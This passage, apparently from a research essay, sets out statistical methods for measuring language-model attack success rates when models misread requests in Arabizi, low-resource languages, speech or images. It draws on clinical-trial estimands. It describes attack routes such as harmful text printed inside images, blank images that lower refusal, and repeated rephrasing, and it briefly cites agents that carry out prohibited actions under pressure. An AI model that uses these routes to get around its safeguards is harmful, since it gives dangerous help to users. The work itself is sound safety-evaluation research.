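Let H(s, c) record whether a request would obtain harmful content if it were written in script s and the model's comprehension were fixed at c. The full-comprehension rate for Arabizi is then E[H(Arabizi, 1)], but perfect decoding gives E[H(Arabic, 1)]. The difference,

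E[H(Arabizi, 1)] − E[H(Arabic, 1)],

is a controlled direct effect, the effect of changing one cause while holding another at a fixed value. Decoding gives the right answer for Arabizi only if this effect is zero.

For at least one model, Gemma-3-27B, perfect decoding would probably badly understate the full-comprehension rate in Arabizi. The earlier calculation, which treats on-topic answers as harmful, implies that the model would comply with at least 14.0% of the Arabizi requests if it understood them all, but with at most about 3% of the same requests in Arabic. The controlled direct effect is then at least 11 percentage points.

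*Conditional separable effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) criticises controlled direct effects in medicine because they require researchers to imagine that they had "somehow" eliminated death. It is unclear how a doctor could use an estimate of a drug's effect on quality of life in a world where nobody dies. Making a model understand every request is more realistic, but training it on more Arabizi, adding a translation beside the request and telling it to read carefully could each change its willingness to comply in a different way.

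*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that reason about images, using harmful instructions printed inside pictures. The researchers kept the pictures and added one of five instructions to the prompt, three of which told the model to read or transcribe the printed words. With the best instruction for each model, 22.9% and 25.2% of the attacks still succeeded. Telling the models to read the words was evidently not enough to make them refuse reliably. However, each instruction that mentioned reading also told the model to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment changed comprehension and willingness together. An instruction to transcribe the words, with no mention of safety, would come closer to a controlled direct effect.

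Another way to change the format while holding comprehension fixed is to leave the request as text and attach a plain white picture. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, using 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The picture clearly changed the models' readiness to refuse in 17 settings, raising it in ten and lowering it in seven.

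They separated this readiness from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Let z(q) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share q of the area below it. Then

- separation = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)
- threshold = −½ × [z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)].

A higher threshold means that the model refuses less. With the blank picture, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%, and 4.8% of harmless ones, down from 20.9%. Calculated from these rates, its separation stayed at about 1.1 while its threshold rose from about 0.25 to 1.10. The model distinguished the two kinds of request as well as before but was much less likely to refuse either.

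In most settings the picture came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so the picture could not change how they first processed the words, yet refusal still changed. The result is therefore close to a controlled direct effect of having an image present. It is not exact, because the separation fell in eight of the 22 settings and the image may have interfered with more than readiness to refuse. A blank picture also differs from one that contains the request. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a typed version of a request can stand in for the original image, and the error could go in either direction.

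Comparing a model's responses to a request and to a clearer version of it does not by itself show why they differ. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) covers cases where the risk is in the speaker or the background sounds, and gives models a text version that states the audible cue. Separate questions test whether the model noticed the cue. If a model responds safely to the text but not to the recording, its answers to these questions help show whether it missed the cue or noticed it and failed to act. Both problems occurred, and some models did not know the appropriate response at all.

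### Weighting the requests the model understood

Statistical adjustment keeps the original format. If a model understands one in five requests of a certain kind, each one it understands can represent five of that kind. The evaluator therefore gives each understood request a weight of 1/p(x), where p(x) is the chance that the model understands request x. This is inverse-probability weighting, and the estimate is

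sum of H/p(x) over understood requests ÷ sum of 1/p(x) over understood requests.

The next table applies it to the earlier example of 500 easy and 500 hard requests.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being understood | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Understood | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Harmful answers | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Weight per understood request | 1.11 | 5 | |
| Understood, weighted | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
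| Harmful answers, weighted | 50 | 250 | 300 |

The weighted rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, which is the full-comprehension rate. The unweighted rate among understood requests was 17.3%. The correction works because the model understands request x with probability p(x) and, if it understands, answers harmfully with probability h(x). The chance of both is p(x) × h(x), so dividing by p(x) leaves h(x).

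Weighting needs an assumption that the evaluator cannot check from the responses alone. Among requests with the same recorded features, the model must comply with those it understands at the same rate as it would comply with those it misreads if it understood them. Suppose the hard requests are of two kinds that the evaluator has not distinguished. The model understands 30% of one kind and complies with 20% of those, while it understands 10% of the other kind and complies with 80% of those. If there are 250 of each, it understands 75 and 25, and gives harmful answers to 15 and 20 of them. The evaluator sees 35 harmful answers to 100 understood hard requests and gives each a weight of 5, which makes 175. Adding 50 for the easy requests gives a rate of 22.5%. The true rate is still 30%, so weighting corrects only about half of the error in the unweighted rate of 14.5%.

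The model must also have some chance of understanding every kind of request, a condition that statisticians call positivity. Suppose it understands only 1% of the hard requests, or five out of 500. Each of those five represents 100 requests, so one more or fewer harmful answer among them changes the overall estimate by 10 percentage points. If the model understands none of them, no hard requests are left to weight, and the estimate falls to 10%, the rate for easy requests.

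The weights are also sensitive to errors when p(x) is small. Estimating a 1% chance as 2% halves a request's weight. Zehavi and Nevo warn of a similar problem in medical trials, where weighting and matching on the estimated probability of belonging to a stratum depend on a correct model for that probability.

An evaluator can sometimes estimate p(x), the probability that the model understands request x, by running each request many times. If a model chooses its words partly at random and understands a recording on six runs out of twenty, the evaluator can calculate how often it complies in those six. Averaging these rates over all the requests removes any bias from differences between requests. The evaluator must still assume that, for any one request, the model would be equally willing to comply on the runs where it understands and the runs where it doesn't. This approach fails for requests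 the model never understands, and it adds nothing for a model that always gives the same response, since p(x) is then either 0 or 1.

### Learning how hard each prompt is from other models

Models differ in which requests they understand, so results from one model may help to estimate how hard a request is for another to refuse. Item response theory, developed for scoring exams, is one way to do this. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a student who happened to get harder questions isn't penalised.

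Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied the theory to safety. They used MultiJail, a public set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and ran each prompt ten times on 61 configurations of commercial models. A configuration was one model with one setting for how randomly it chooses words. GPT-5.2 judged the roughly 1.9 million responses. The researchers then modelled the chance that configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

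P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θⱼ, the configuration's general tendency to respond safely
- δⱼL, how much that tendency changes in language L
- βᵢ, how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English
- γL, the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts
- τᵢL, any further difficulty of this prompt in this language
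- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

For example, if αᵢ is 1, θⱼ is 2 and every other term is 0, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. If the language adds 0.5 to the difficulty and the prompt adds another 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%. Many combinations of these terms could fit the same responses, so the researchers set the language terms to zero in English. They also anchored the scale with 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language.

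The results contradict the usual expectation that English is the safest language. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English, including all 16 from the Grok family. The largest values of τ tended to involve theft, weapons and other physical harms. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 largest values involved severe mistranslations, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". The model also predicted responses fairly well in a language left out of the fitting, ranking a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time.

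None of these terms measures comprehension. The term θ, which the researchers describe as safety robustness, summarises how often a configuration's responses count as safe. If a model misreads a prompt and the judge labels its irrelevant reply safe, the misreading raises its estimated θ or δ. PALO, which rarely gave unsafe responses in Urdu because it understood so little, could therefore appear especially good at responding safely in Urdu. Even γ, which they call language processing difficulty, comes only from safe and unsafe labels, so it would fall rather than rise if models gave harmless replies because a language confused them.

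The researchers recognised this risk and checked the Grok family's responses for signs of incomprehension. Only 2.2% showed any, and correcting for these changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than 1%. The check used only the responses, so it could miss refusals of prompts that the model hadn't understood. Even so, incomprehension is unlikely to explain the English result. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If Grok were equally willing to comply in both languages and misread prompts never led to unsafe responses, it would have to misread about 44% of the Bengali prompts to produce that difference (this calculation is not in the paper).

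The same method could adjust for comprehension if an evaluator treated every misread response as missing instead of safe. Zhang, Patel and colleagues do this for invalid responses, but only 0.7% of responses were invalid. In the earlier comparison, Model B understood mostly easy requests, while Model A understood every request and was as willing as B to comply with each kind. The evaluator could use Model A's responses to estimate which requests were hard to refuse and adjust B's score accordingly, so the two models would get about the same θ. This works only if the same requests are hard to refuse for every model, apart from differences that the other terms capture. It also assumes that data are missing at random, which here means that misreading a request is unrelated to willingness to comply once the statistical model accounts for these terms. An evaluator could study whether the two are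 related by adding a separate equation for comprehension, fitted to a separate comprehension test. This is a suggestion, and none of the published safety scores described here come from such a model.

### Can a format be split into two parts?

Stensrud and colleagues propose a different way to handle outcomes that death cuts short. They ask researchers to describe two parts of the treatment, one that affects survival and one that affects quality of life without affecting survival, instead of asking who would survive under either treatment. In their example, a chemotherapy slows a cancer but also damages the lining of the mouth and gut. A modified drug might still slow the cancer without causing ulcers and diarrhoea.

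A trial could then give the two parts in every combination. The conditional separable effect is the effect of adding or removing the part that affects only quality of life, among patients who would survive with the other part held fixed. Researchers could identify these patients, but they can't identify the principal stratum of patients who would survive under either treatment. They could also test the split by checking whether the part assumed not to affect survival changes the death rate.

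For safety tests, the equivalent is to split a format into a part u that affects understanding and a part r that affects only refusal. The conditional separable effect would be

E[H(r = 1, u) − H(r = 0, u) | C(u) = 1],

the change in harmful compliance from adding the refusal part, among the requests the model understands with u held fixed. The blank picture is a plausible candidate for part of r. An evaluator could attach it to typed requests and use a summary test to check that comprehension stays the same.

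The split is incomplete, though, because a full experiment would need a request printed in an image with no image present, which is impossible. Printing the words in the picture may also affect refusal in ways that a blank picture does not, for example if safety training used mainly typed requests. Stensrud and colleagues require the two parts together to reproduce the effect of the original treatment, and a blank picture plus harder-to-read words may not do that.

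Arabizi is harder to split, because the Latin letters that make a request difficult to read could also weaken refusal. An evaluator could put a harmless Arabizi sentence beside a request in ordinary Arabic, much as Zhang, Feng and colleagues added a blank picture. This would test whether the presence of Arabizi changes refusal, but not what happens when the harmful words are in Arabizi. Stensrud and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot describe a plausible split, it is unclear why anyone should care about an effect that bypasses survival, including the effect on patients who would survive either way. That seems too strict for safety tests, where a developer may want to know whether a model will refuse the Arabizi requests it understands.

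*Causal Inference for All* (Zhao, Stensrud and Wang, 2026) extends separable effects from survivors to all patients, using repeated measurements up to the time of death. The extension is simpler for requests, because harmful compliance is already defined as 0 when a misread request produces no harmful content. An evaluator can compare all requests with and without the blank picture. But the more requests a model misreads in both versions, the closer the difference will be to zero, because the picture cannot change a refusal that did not depend on the actual request.

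### Is comprehension really the missing step?

All of these methods treat comprehension as something a model either has or lacks. Evidence from models' internal representations suggests that a model can detect a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of web text, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six with very little, such as Swahili and Khmer.

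To see whether the models still detected harm, the researchers measured the models' internal activity on requests in the ten well-resourced languages. They subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction in the space of possible activity, and used a request's position along it as a harmfulness score. In most of the other languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even when the models seldom refused. But the scores for harmful requests had shifted downwards, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse.

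The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of the six languages to adjust a classifier. When it labelled a request harmful, they pushed the models' activity along the harmfulness direction, and when it labelled a request harmless, they removed that direction from the activity. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Much of the information needed to refuse was therefore available in the models without any decoding or translation.

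Having that information may fall well short of understanding the request. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Amharic, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but the classifier identified 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests from Qwen's internal activity. A few familiar words might be enough to suggest danger, especially as the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. For 52.1% of all the harmful Amharic requests, the classifier identified the request as harmful and the researchers pushed Qwen's activity towards refusal, but Qwen still did not refuse.

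Adding the direction could also increase refusal without the model understanding the request. Aziz and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a similar direction made models refuse harmless requests. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that information about harm was readable at many points inside the audio models tested, but removing it from the part that connects the audio to the language model had little effect on refusal. Finding a signal inside a model therefore does not show that the model uses it there. Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence that their models use the direction, because removing it sharply reduced refusal in the well-resourced languages.

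These results agree with Bin Safi's recovery tests, in which models could often identify a meaning they did not act on. If detecting the harm counts as understanding, many of these failures already belong in the full-comprehension rate, and developers need to connect detection to refusal. If understanding requires using the meaning in the response, these failures are still comprehension failures.

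Other models seem to miss the harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested whether nine models could identify both the user's intent and the resulting harm in spoken requests. None of the open-source models understood more than about half the requests. For seven of the nine models, all open-source, the most common failure was neither understanding the request nor refusing it. Better comprehension might help these models refuse, whereas the models that Aziz and colleagues studied often already detected the harm. A developer who wants to fix a low refusal rate therefore needs to test for both problems in the model and format concerned.

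## Which quantity answers which safety question?

The overall rate, the comprehension-conditioned rate, the full-comprehension rate and the rate among always-understood requests can differ widely for the same model, even when all four are correct. Which one to report depends on the decision it will inform. Drug regulators faced a similar choice in trials where patients stop treatment or die, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to safety tests.

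### Five strategies from clinical trials

The vocabulary comes from the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) usually known as E9(R1). Drug regulators in the United States, Europe and China use ICH's guidelines. Kahan and colleagues explain E9(R1) in their introduction to estimands.

E9(R1) defines an estimand by four attributes: the treatments compared, the population, the variable measured for each patient, and the summary used to compare the groups. In a safety test, the treatments could be typed and spoken input, the population a list of harmful requests, the variable harmful compliance, and the summary the difference between two rates.

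An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or prevents it from existing. A patient might stop the drug, take an additional one or die. A misunderstanding fits this description because it changes what a harmless response means. ICH lists five strategies for such events:

- Treatment policy: use the outcome whether or not the event occurred. For requests, this gives the overall rate.
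- Composite: make the event part of the outcome, as when a trial counts stopping a drug because of side effects as a failure. An evaluator would count a misread request as a failure alongside a harmful answer.
- Hypothetical: ask what the outcome would have been without the event. This gives the full-comprehension rate.
- Principal stratum: study, for example, only patients who would avoid the event under either treatment. The equivalent is the always-understood requests.
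- While on treatment: use only outcomes from before the event. In a long conversation, an evaluator could count harmful answers up to the first misunderstanding.

The choice of quantity can reverse a safety ranking. The next table applies the strategies to Param2-17B and Sarvam-105B, the two Indian models that Choi and colleagues tested on the same Hindi attacks. The calculations are not in their paper. They count every irrelevant reply as a misreading and are based on the assumption that a model must understand a request to give harmful help.

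| Strategy | What the score counts | Param2-17B | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Harmful answers, out of all requests | 24.2% | 34.7% |
| Composite | Harmful answers and misread requests, out of all requests | 96.9% | 36.3% |
| Hypothetical | Harmful answers if the model understood everything | 24.2% to 96.9% | 34.7% to 36.3% |
| Principal stratum | Harmful answers, out of requests both models understood | 88% to 94% | 0% to 100% |
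| While on treatment | Harmful answers before a misreading | Does not apply to single requests | Does not apply to single requests |

Param2-17B looks safer under the treatment policy strategy and much worse under the composite one. The principal stratum row is uninformative for Sarvam-105B because that model engaged with nearly every prompt, and the published shares do not show how it responded to the quarter of prompts that Param2-17B also engaged with. The individual responses would show this.

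Some evaluators already use a composite outcome without calling it one. The scoring instructions in *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, give no safety credit for incoherent or irrelevant output. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two open models in ten languages by government AI institutes. It counts a response as acceptable only if it is both safe and relevant. It concludes that safeguards are slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but irrelevant responses could account for some of that difference.

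Comparing two rates that are each limited to requests the model understood matches none of the five ICH strategies. It resembles comparing only the patients who survived in each arm of a trial. ICH warns against confusing such a subset, chosen by what actually happened to the patients, with a principal stratum.

### Where the comparison with trials is loose

The while-on-treatment strategy fits worst. A patient may have months of measurements before stopping a drug, but a model that misreads a single request usually does so before it writes anything, which leaves no earlier output to score. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) object that even for trials, this strategy describes what to do with the data but doesn't state the estimand.

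They also separate failures to follow the treatment plan from events that make the outcome impossible, such as a death from cancer in a study of heart attacks. E9(R1) groups both together as intercurrent events. A misreading resembles the death from cancer if a model cannot give harmful help without understanding the request. Hernán and colleagues describe a total effect, which counts the outcome as absent when such a death occurs. The difference between two overall rates is a total effect in this sense. However, that condition fails for the small models that passed on harmful web pages without understanding what the user wanted.

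The hypothetical strategy needs a precise scenario. ICH gives the example "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If the model understood the request" is just as vague unless the evaluator says how the model came to understand it.

Evaluators also have to distinguish misreadings from missing data. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of AI models carrying out simulated cyberattacks, withdrew an earlier finding that Claude refused 42% of the time, because the supposed refusals were failures of an overloaded service. A run that fails this way contains no response from the model, so the evaluator should repeat it. An intercurrent event, as ICH uses the term, is different because it also happens in ordinary practice, and the question should account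 for it. The 100 prompts that were too long for CroissantLLM are therefore not missing data, since users who sent them would get the same error.

### Matching the quantity to the decision

The next table is a proposal that applies these distinctions to five common decisions.

| Decision | Fitting quantity | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model as it is | Overall rate, weighted by how common each kind of request is | Responses to realistic requests, and an estimate of how often users send each kind | Users will send similar requests in similar forms |
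| Which of two safety-training methods to use | Difference on always-understood requests, beside the difference in overall rates | Both versions' responses to the same harmful and harmless requests, with comprehension labels | The comprehension test is equally accurate for both versions |
| Whether speech or images weaken refusal | Difference between formats on always-understood requests | Every request in both formats, with fresh responses for scoring | The comprehension test is equally accurate in both formats |
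| How risk will change once comprehension improves | Full-comprehension rate, with bounds | Clearer versions of the requests, or results weighted to represent the misread ones | The model would treat misread requests like similar ones it understood |
| How exposed the model is to a user who rephrases | Share of requests that obtain harmful content within a set number of attempts | Whole sessions in which testers rephrase | Testers are as skilled and persistent as real users |

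For a release decision, a misreading should count as harmless if it will be harmless in use. The overall rate also needs no comprehension test. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of practitioners' questions about E9(R1), mentions one advantage of the treatment policy strategy, that it can cover events nobody thought to specify. An overall rate likewise includes the effect of failures the evaluator never looked for.

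However, the test requests may not match what users send. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests in their hate category and 84.8% in their sexual category. Because sexual requests are about 42 times as common as hateful ones, by their formula the model would fail to refuse about 900 sexual requests and 7 hateful ones in every 100,000 queries.

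This formula needs to change for models that misread requests. For the ten models that Bin Safi tested in Arabizi, counting every non-refusal instead of only the on-topic answers would overstate exposure about fifteenfold. Multiplying the overall rate of harmful compliance by prevalence avoids this error.

When a misreading does harm by itself, a composite outcome is a better measure than the overall rate. If a user describes a plan for suicide and the model replies about something else, the response contains nothing dangerous but still fails the user.

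Comparing two safety-training methods requires more detail, because training can change what a model understands. In this invented example, a developer runs 1,000 harmful requests on two versions of a model, one trained with an old method and the other with a new one.

| | Requests | Harmful answers, old method | Harmful answers, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood by both versions | 600 | 120 | 90 |
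| Understood only by the old version | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Understood only by the new version | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Understood by neither | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 120 |

The overall rate falls from 20% to 12%. Of that 8-point improvement, 3 points come from requests that both versions understood, where harmful answers fell by 30. The other 5 points come from changes in comprehension, which removed 80 harmful answers and added 30. Most of the improvement could therefore disappear if a later update restored the lost comprehension. The conditioned rate also falls, from 25% to 18.5%, but it cannot separate these two sources of improvement.

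Harmless requests help detect such a loss. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) judges training methods by how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, since a model can look safe by refusing everything. An evaluator should also count how many harmless requests the model answers properly, because a model that misunderstands a harmless request may still not refuse it.

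In comparisons of text with speech or images, results on the always-understood requests measure the format's effect on refusal, while the overall rates measure its effect on harm. Hernán and colleagues share Tchetgen Tchetgen's objection that nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum, and they prefer populations that researchers can describe before treatment starts. For requests, paired runs address the first concern by identifying the members, and describing the always-understood requests partly addresses the second.

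The overall rate is most misleading as a forecast of what happens when comprehension improves, because it depends on the current level of comprehension. The full-comprehension rate is the right quantity to estimate for this forecast, but improving comprehension may also change how a model refuses.

Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B may refuse by a different mechanism when they read a script well, so their behaviour on poorly understood scripts could be a weak guide to their behaviour on scripts they read well. Bin Safi found some evidence of this in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the internal component linked to refusal in Arabic undid all 17 refusals tested in Arabizi. The model read Leetspeak better, and the equivalent component from English accounted for only 12 of 41 refusals in that script. Llama-3.2-3B also read Leetspeak well, and removing its English component undid at most 2% of refusals.

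A user who rephrases a request gets more than one chance to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unmodified prompts, using a setting that makes word choice highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, compared with 31% for a single response in the study that supplied the prompts. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts were not clearly harmful, but the increase is large.

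Single-attempt rates are not enough to determine how likely a user is to succeed by retrying. Suppose a model understands 20% of attempts and complies with half of those, so each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If both chances are independent on every attempt, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But if the model always complies with half of the requests once it understands them and always refuses the rest, the probability across all requests is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 45%. As the number of attempts grows, the first probability approaches 100% and the second approaches 50%, which is the full-comprehension rate.

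Evaluators therefore need to test whole sessions. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, measures how often an agent that first refuses later carries out the prohibited action under continued pressure. An evaluator could likewise measure how often a model that first misreads a request later carries out the prohibited action.

The comprehension-conditioned rate is useful for diagnosis and for calculating other quantities, but the table does not list it as the answer for any of these decisions. It can support a ranking if the models understood nearly the same requests, or if there is good evidence that comprehension is unrelated to willingness to comply. Readers cannot check either condition from a published conditioned rate alone.

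### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the estimands would support the claim at issue. They ask evaluators to define the estimand through a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, how the harmful goals are distributed, and what the attacker can do.

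If two models are tested with the same goals, success criteria and attackers, and the judge is accurate, their overall rates show which model gives more harmful help, even if one model misreads most of the requests. The rates don't show which model has better safeguards, so the evaluator has to state which claim they are meant to support.

Two comprehension-conditioned rates usually fail the coherence condition, because each describes a different set of goals. An evaluator who gave both models the same list of goals and used the same judge could easily miss this, because the threat model specifies the goals before any model responds and has no separate entry for a filter applied afterwards.

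The argument can apply to comprehension if the evaluator defines the estimand to include only requests the model understood. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar case, noting that children's intelligence test scores may not be comparable if some of the children don't speak the language of the test.

Their analysis of judges also applies to comprehension. If a judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures, a model whose true success rate is α has an expected measured rate of

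*t* × α + *f* × (1 − α).

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This means *t* and *f* are 0.76 and 0.16 for one model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't make the measured rates comparable, because the kinds of error also matter. A comprehension test can distort a comparison in the same way, and its errors also change the denominator.

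### How large is the problem beside other scoring choices?

Even when models understand every request, safety scores depend heavily on the scorer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied five benchmarks that take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. The study separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the cut-off for an unsafe response. It ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts and applied all five scorers to the same responses, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

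The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because the sample is small.

Scorers can disagree widely about the same responses. For responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97.4% unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer labelled about 12% unsafe. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations of benchmark and scorer, but one model trained for finance moved across nine rank positions. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy.

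The choice of scorer is likely to matter far more than the choice of denominator for a model that understands almost every request. Leaving out irrelevant replies raises Sarvam-105B's attack success rate by only 0.6 points. But the denominator can matter as much as the scorer, or more, when a model often misreads requests. Leaving out irrelevant replies adds 10.6 points for Flamingo on mixed speech without English and 64.4 points for Param2-17B. These differences are not directly comparable to a standard deviation, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

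The scorer also affects how misread requests count. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost any response that looks like an answer as unsafe, so it would probably count many coherent answers to misread requests as unsafe. StrongREJECT gives such responses little or no score. Changing the scorer can therefore change the apparent effect of misunderstanding, even if the denominator stays the same.

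### A minimum report

A reader who has the following five items can work out most of the quantities in the decision table, or at least their limits:

1. The share of every outcome among all requests: harmful answers, harmless answers to the actual request, refusals, off-topic text and unusable text, with a separate count of technical failures.
2. The comprehension test, its cut-off, and its error rates in each condition.
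3. Harmful answers as a share of all requests and of understood requests, with the counts behind both.
4. For a comparison, the number of requests understood under both conditions, under only one, and under neither, with the harmful answers in each group.
5. Bounds on the full-comprehension rate, or a check of how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

Clinical trials set a precedent. ICH asks that trial reports give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each treatment group. It also recommends stating the proportion of patients in a principal stratum when that is available.

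For the outcome shares, Vij and colleagues added an "N.A." label during their test, and they recommend further labels for invented, off-topic and garbled responses. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) has a separate code for "incapability masquerading as refusal". Khan and Hadfield-Menell also recommend that evaluators publish the judge model's version, instructions, scale and cut-off.

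The next table gives the five items for Qwen3-8B in Arabizi, using results that Bin Safi published. It again uses on-topic answers as a proxy for harmful ones and engagement as a proxy for comprehension. The last three rows are new calculations from rounded percentages.

| Item | Qwen3-8B in Arabizi |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | 14% refused, about 4% on topic, about 82% off topic or unusable |
| Comprehension test | Chose 85.5% of meanings correctly with Arabic options and 63.0% with English ones, on 50 requests; for all models together, two judges agreed on engagement for 76.7% of 60 Arabizi responses |
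| Both denominators | About 8 of 200 requests (4%), and about 8 of 36 engaged responses (22%) |
| Requests engaged in both Arabic and Arabizi | Between 12% and 18% of the list |
| Bounds on the full-comprehension rate | About 4% to 86% |

The bounds are wide, so we can't tell from either the 4% or the 22% figure what the model would do if it acted on the meaning of every request.

Bounds can also be too cautious, in which case a tipping-point analysis may help. ICH describes this as finding how far an assumption must fail to change the interpretation. Param2-17B misread 72.7% of the Hindi attacks. If it would comply with more than about 17% of those once it understood them, its full-comprehension rate would exceed 36.3%, the highest rate possible for Sarvam-105B. Param2-17B complied with 88.6% of the attacks it engaged with, so its safeguards are very probably weaker, even though the two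 models' bounds overlap. This conclusion depends on the judge's labels and on irrelevant replies being misreadings.

### Costs and the need for one number

Outcome shares, both denominators and simple bounds take almost no extra work once a judge has labelled the responses. Paired comparisons take more. Running 1,000 requests once in two formats produces 2,000 responses. Running them ten times per format to find the always-understood requests, then running the whole list once more in both formats, would produce 22,000. The last run could be smaller if the evaluator scored only the always-understood requests.

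People who can check the labels may be harder to find than computing time. In the test by Vij and colleagues, the automated judge and human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most languages had few reviewers, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. An evaluator with a small budget could have people check a random sample from each condition and report the resulting uncertainty.

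A table of five items may be no use to a customer choosing a model or an official setting a limit, who needs one number. More numbers also give developers more opportunities to advertise the most flattering one. Drug regulators have an answer to both concerns. ICH requires a trial's protocol to name a primary estimand in advance, while allowing others in supporting roles.

Safety evaluators could choose the headline number to fit the decision before they see any results. This matters for regulation because, according to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, rules such as the EU's AI Act require evaluations without specifying what counts as valid evidence, which leaves developers free to choose prompts, scorers and cut-offs. For a release decision, the headline could be the overall rate of harmful responses, with the share of misread requests beside it. Param2-17B's entry would then be "24.2% harmful,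 72.7% irrelevant or incoherent", which fits on a leaderboard and makes readers less likely to mistake the low attack success rate for reliable refusal.
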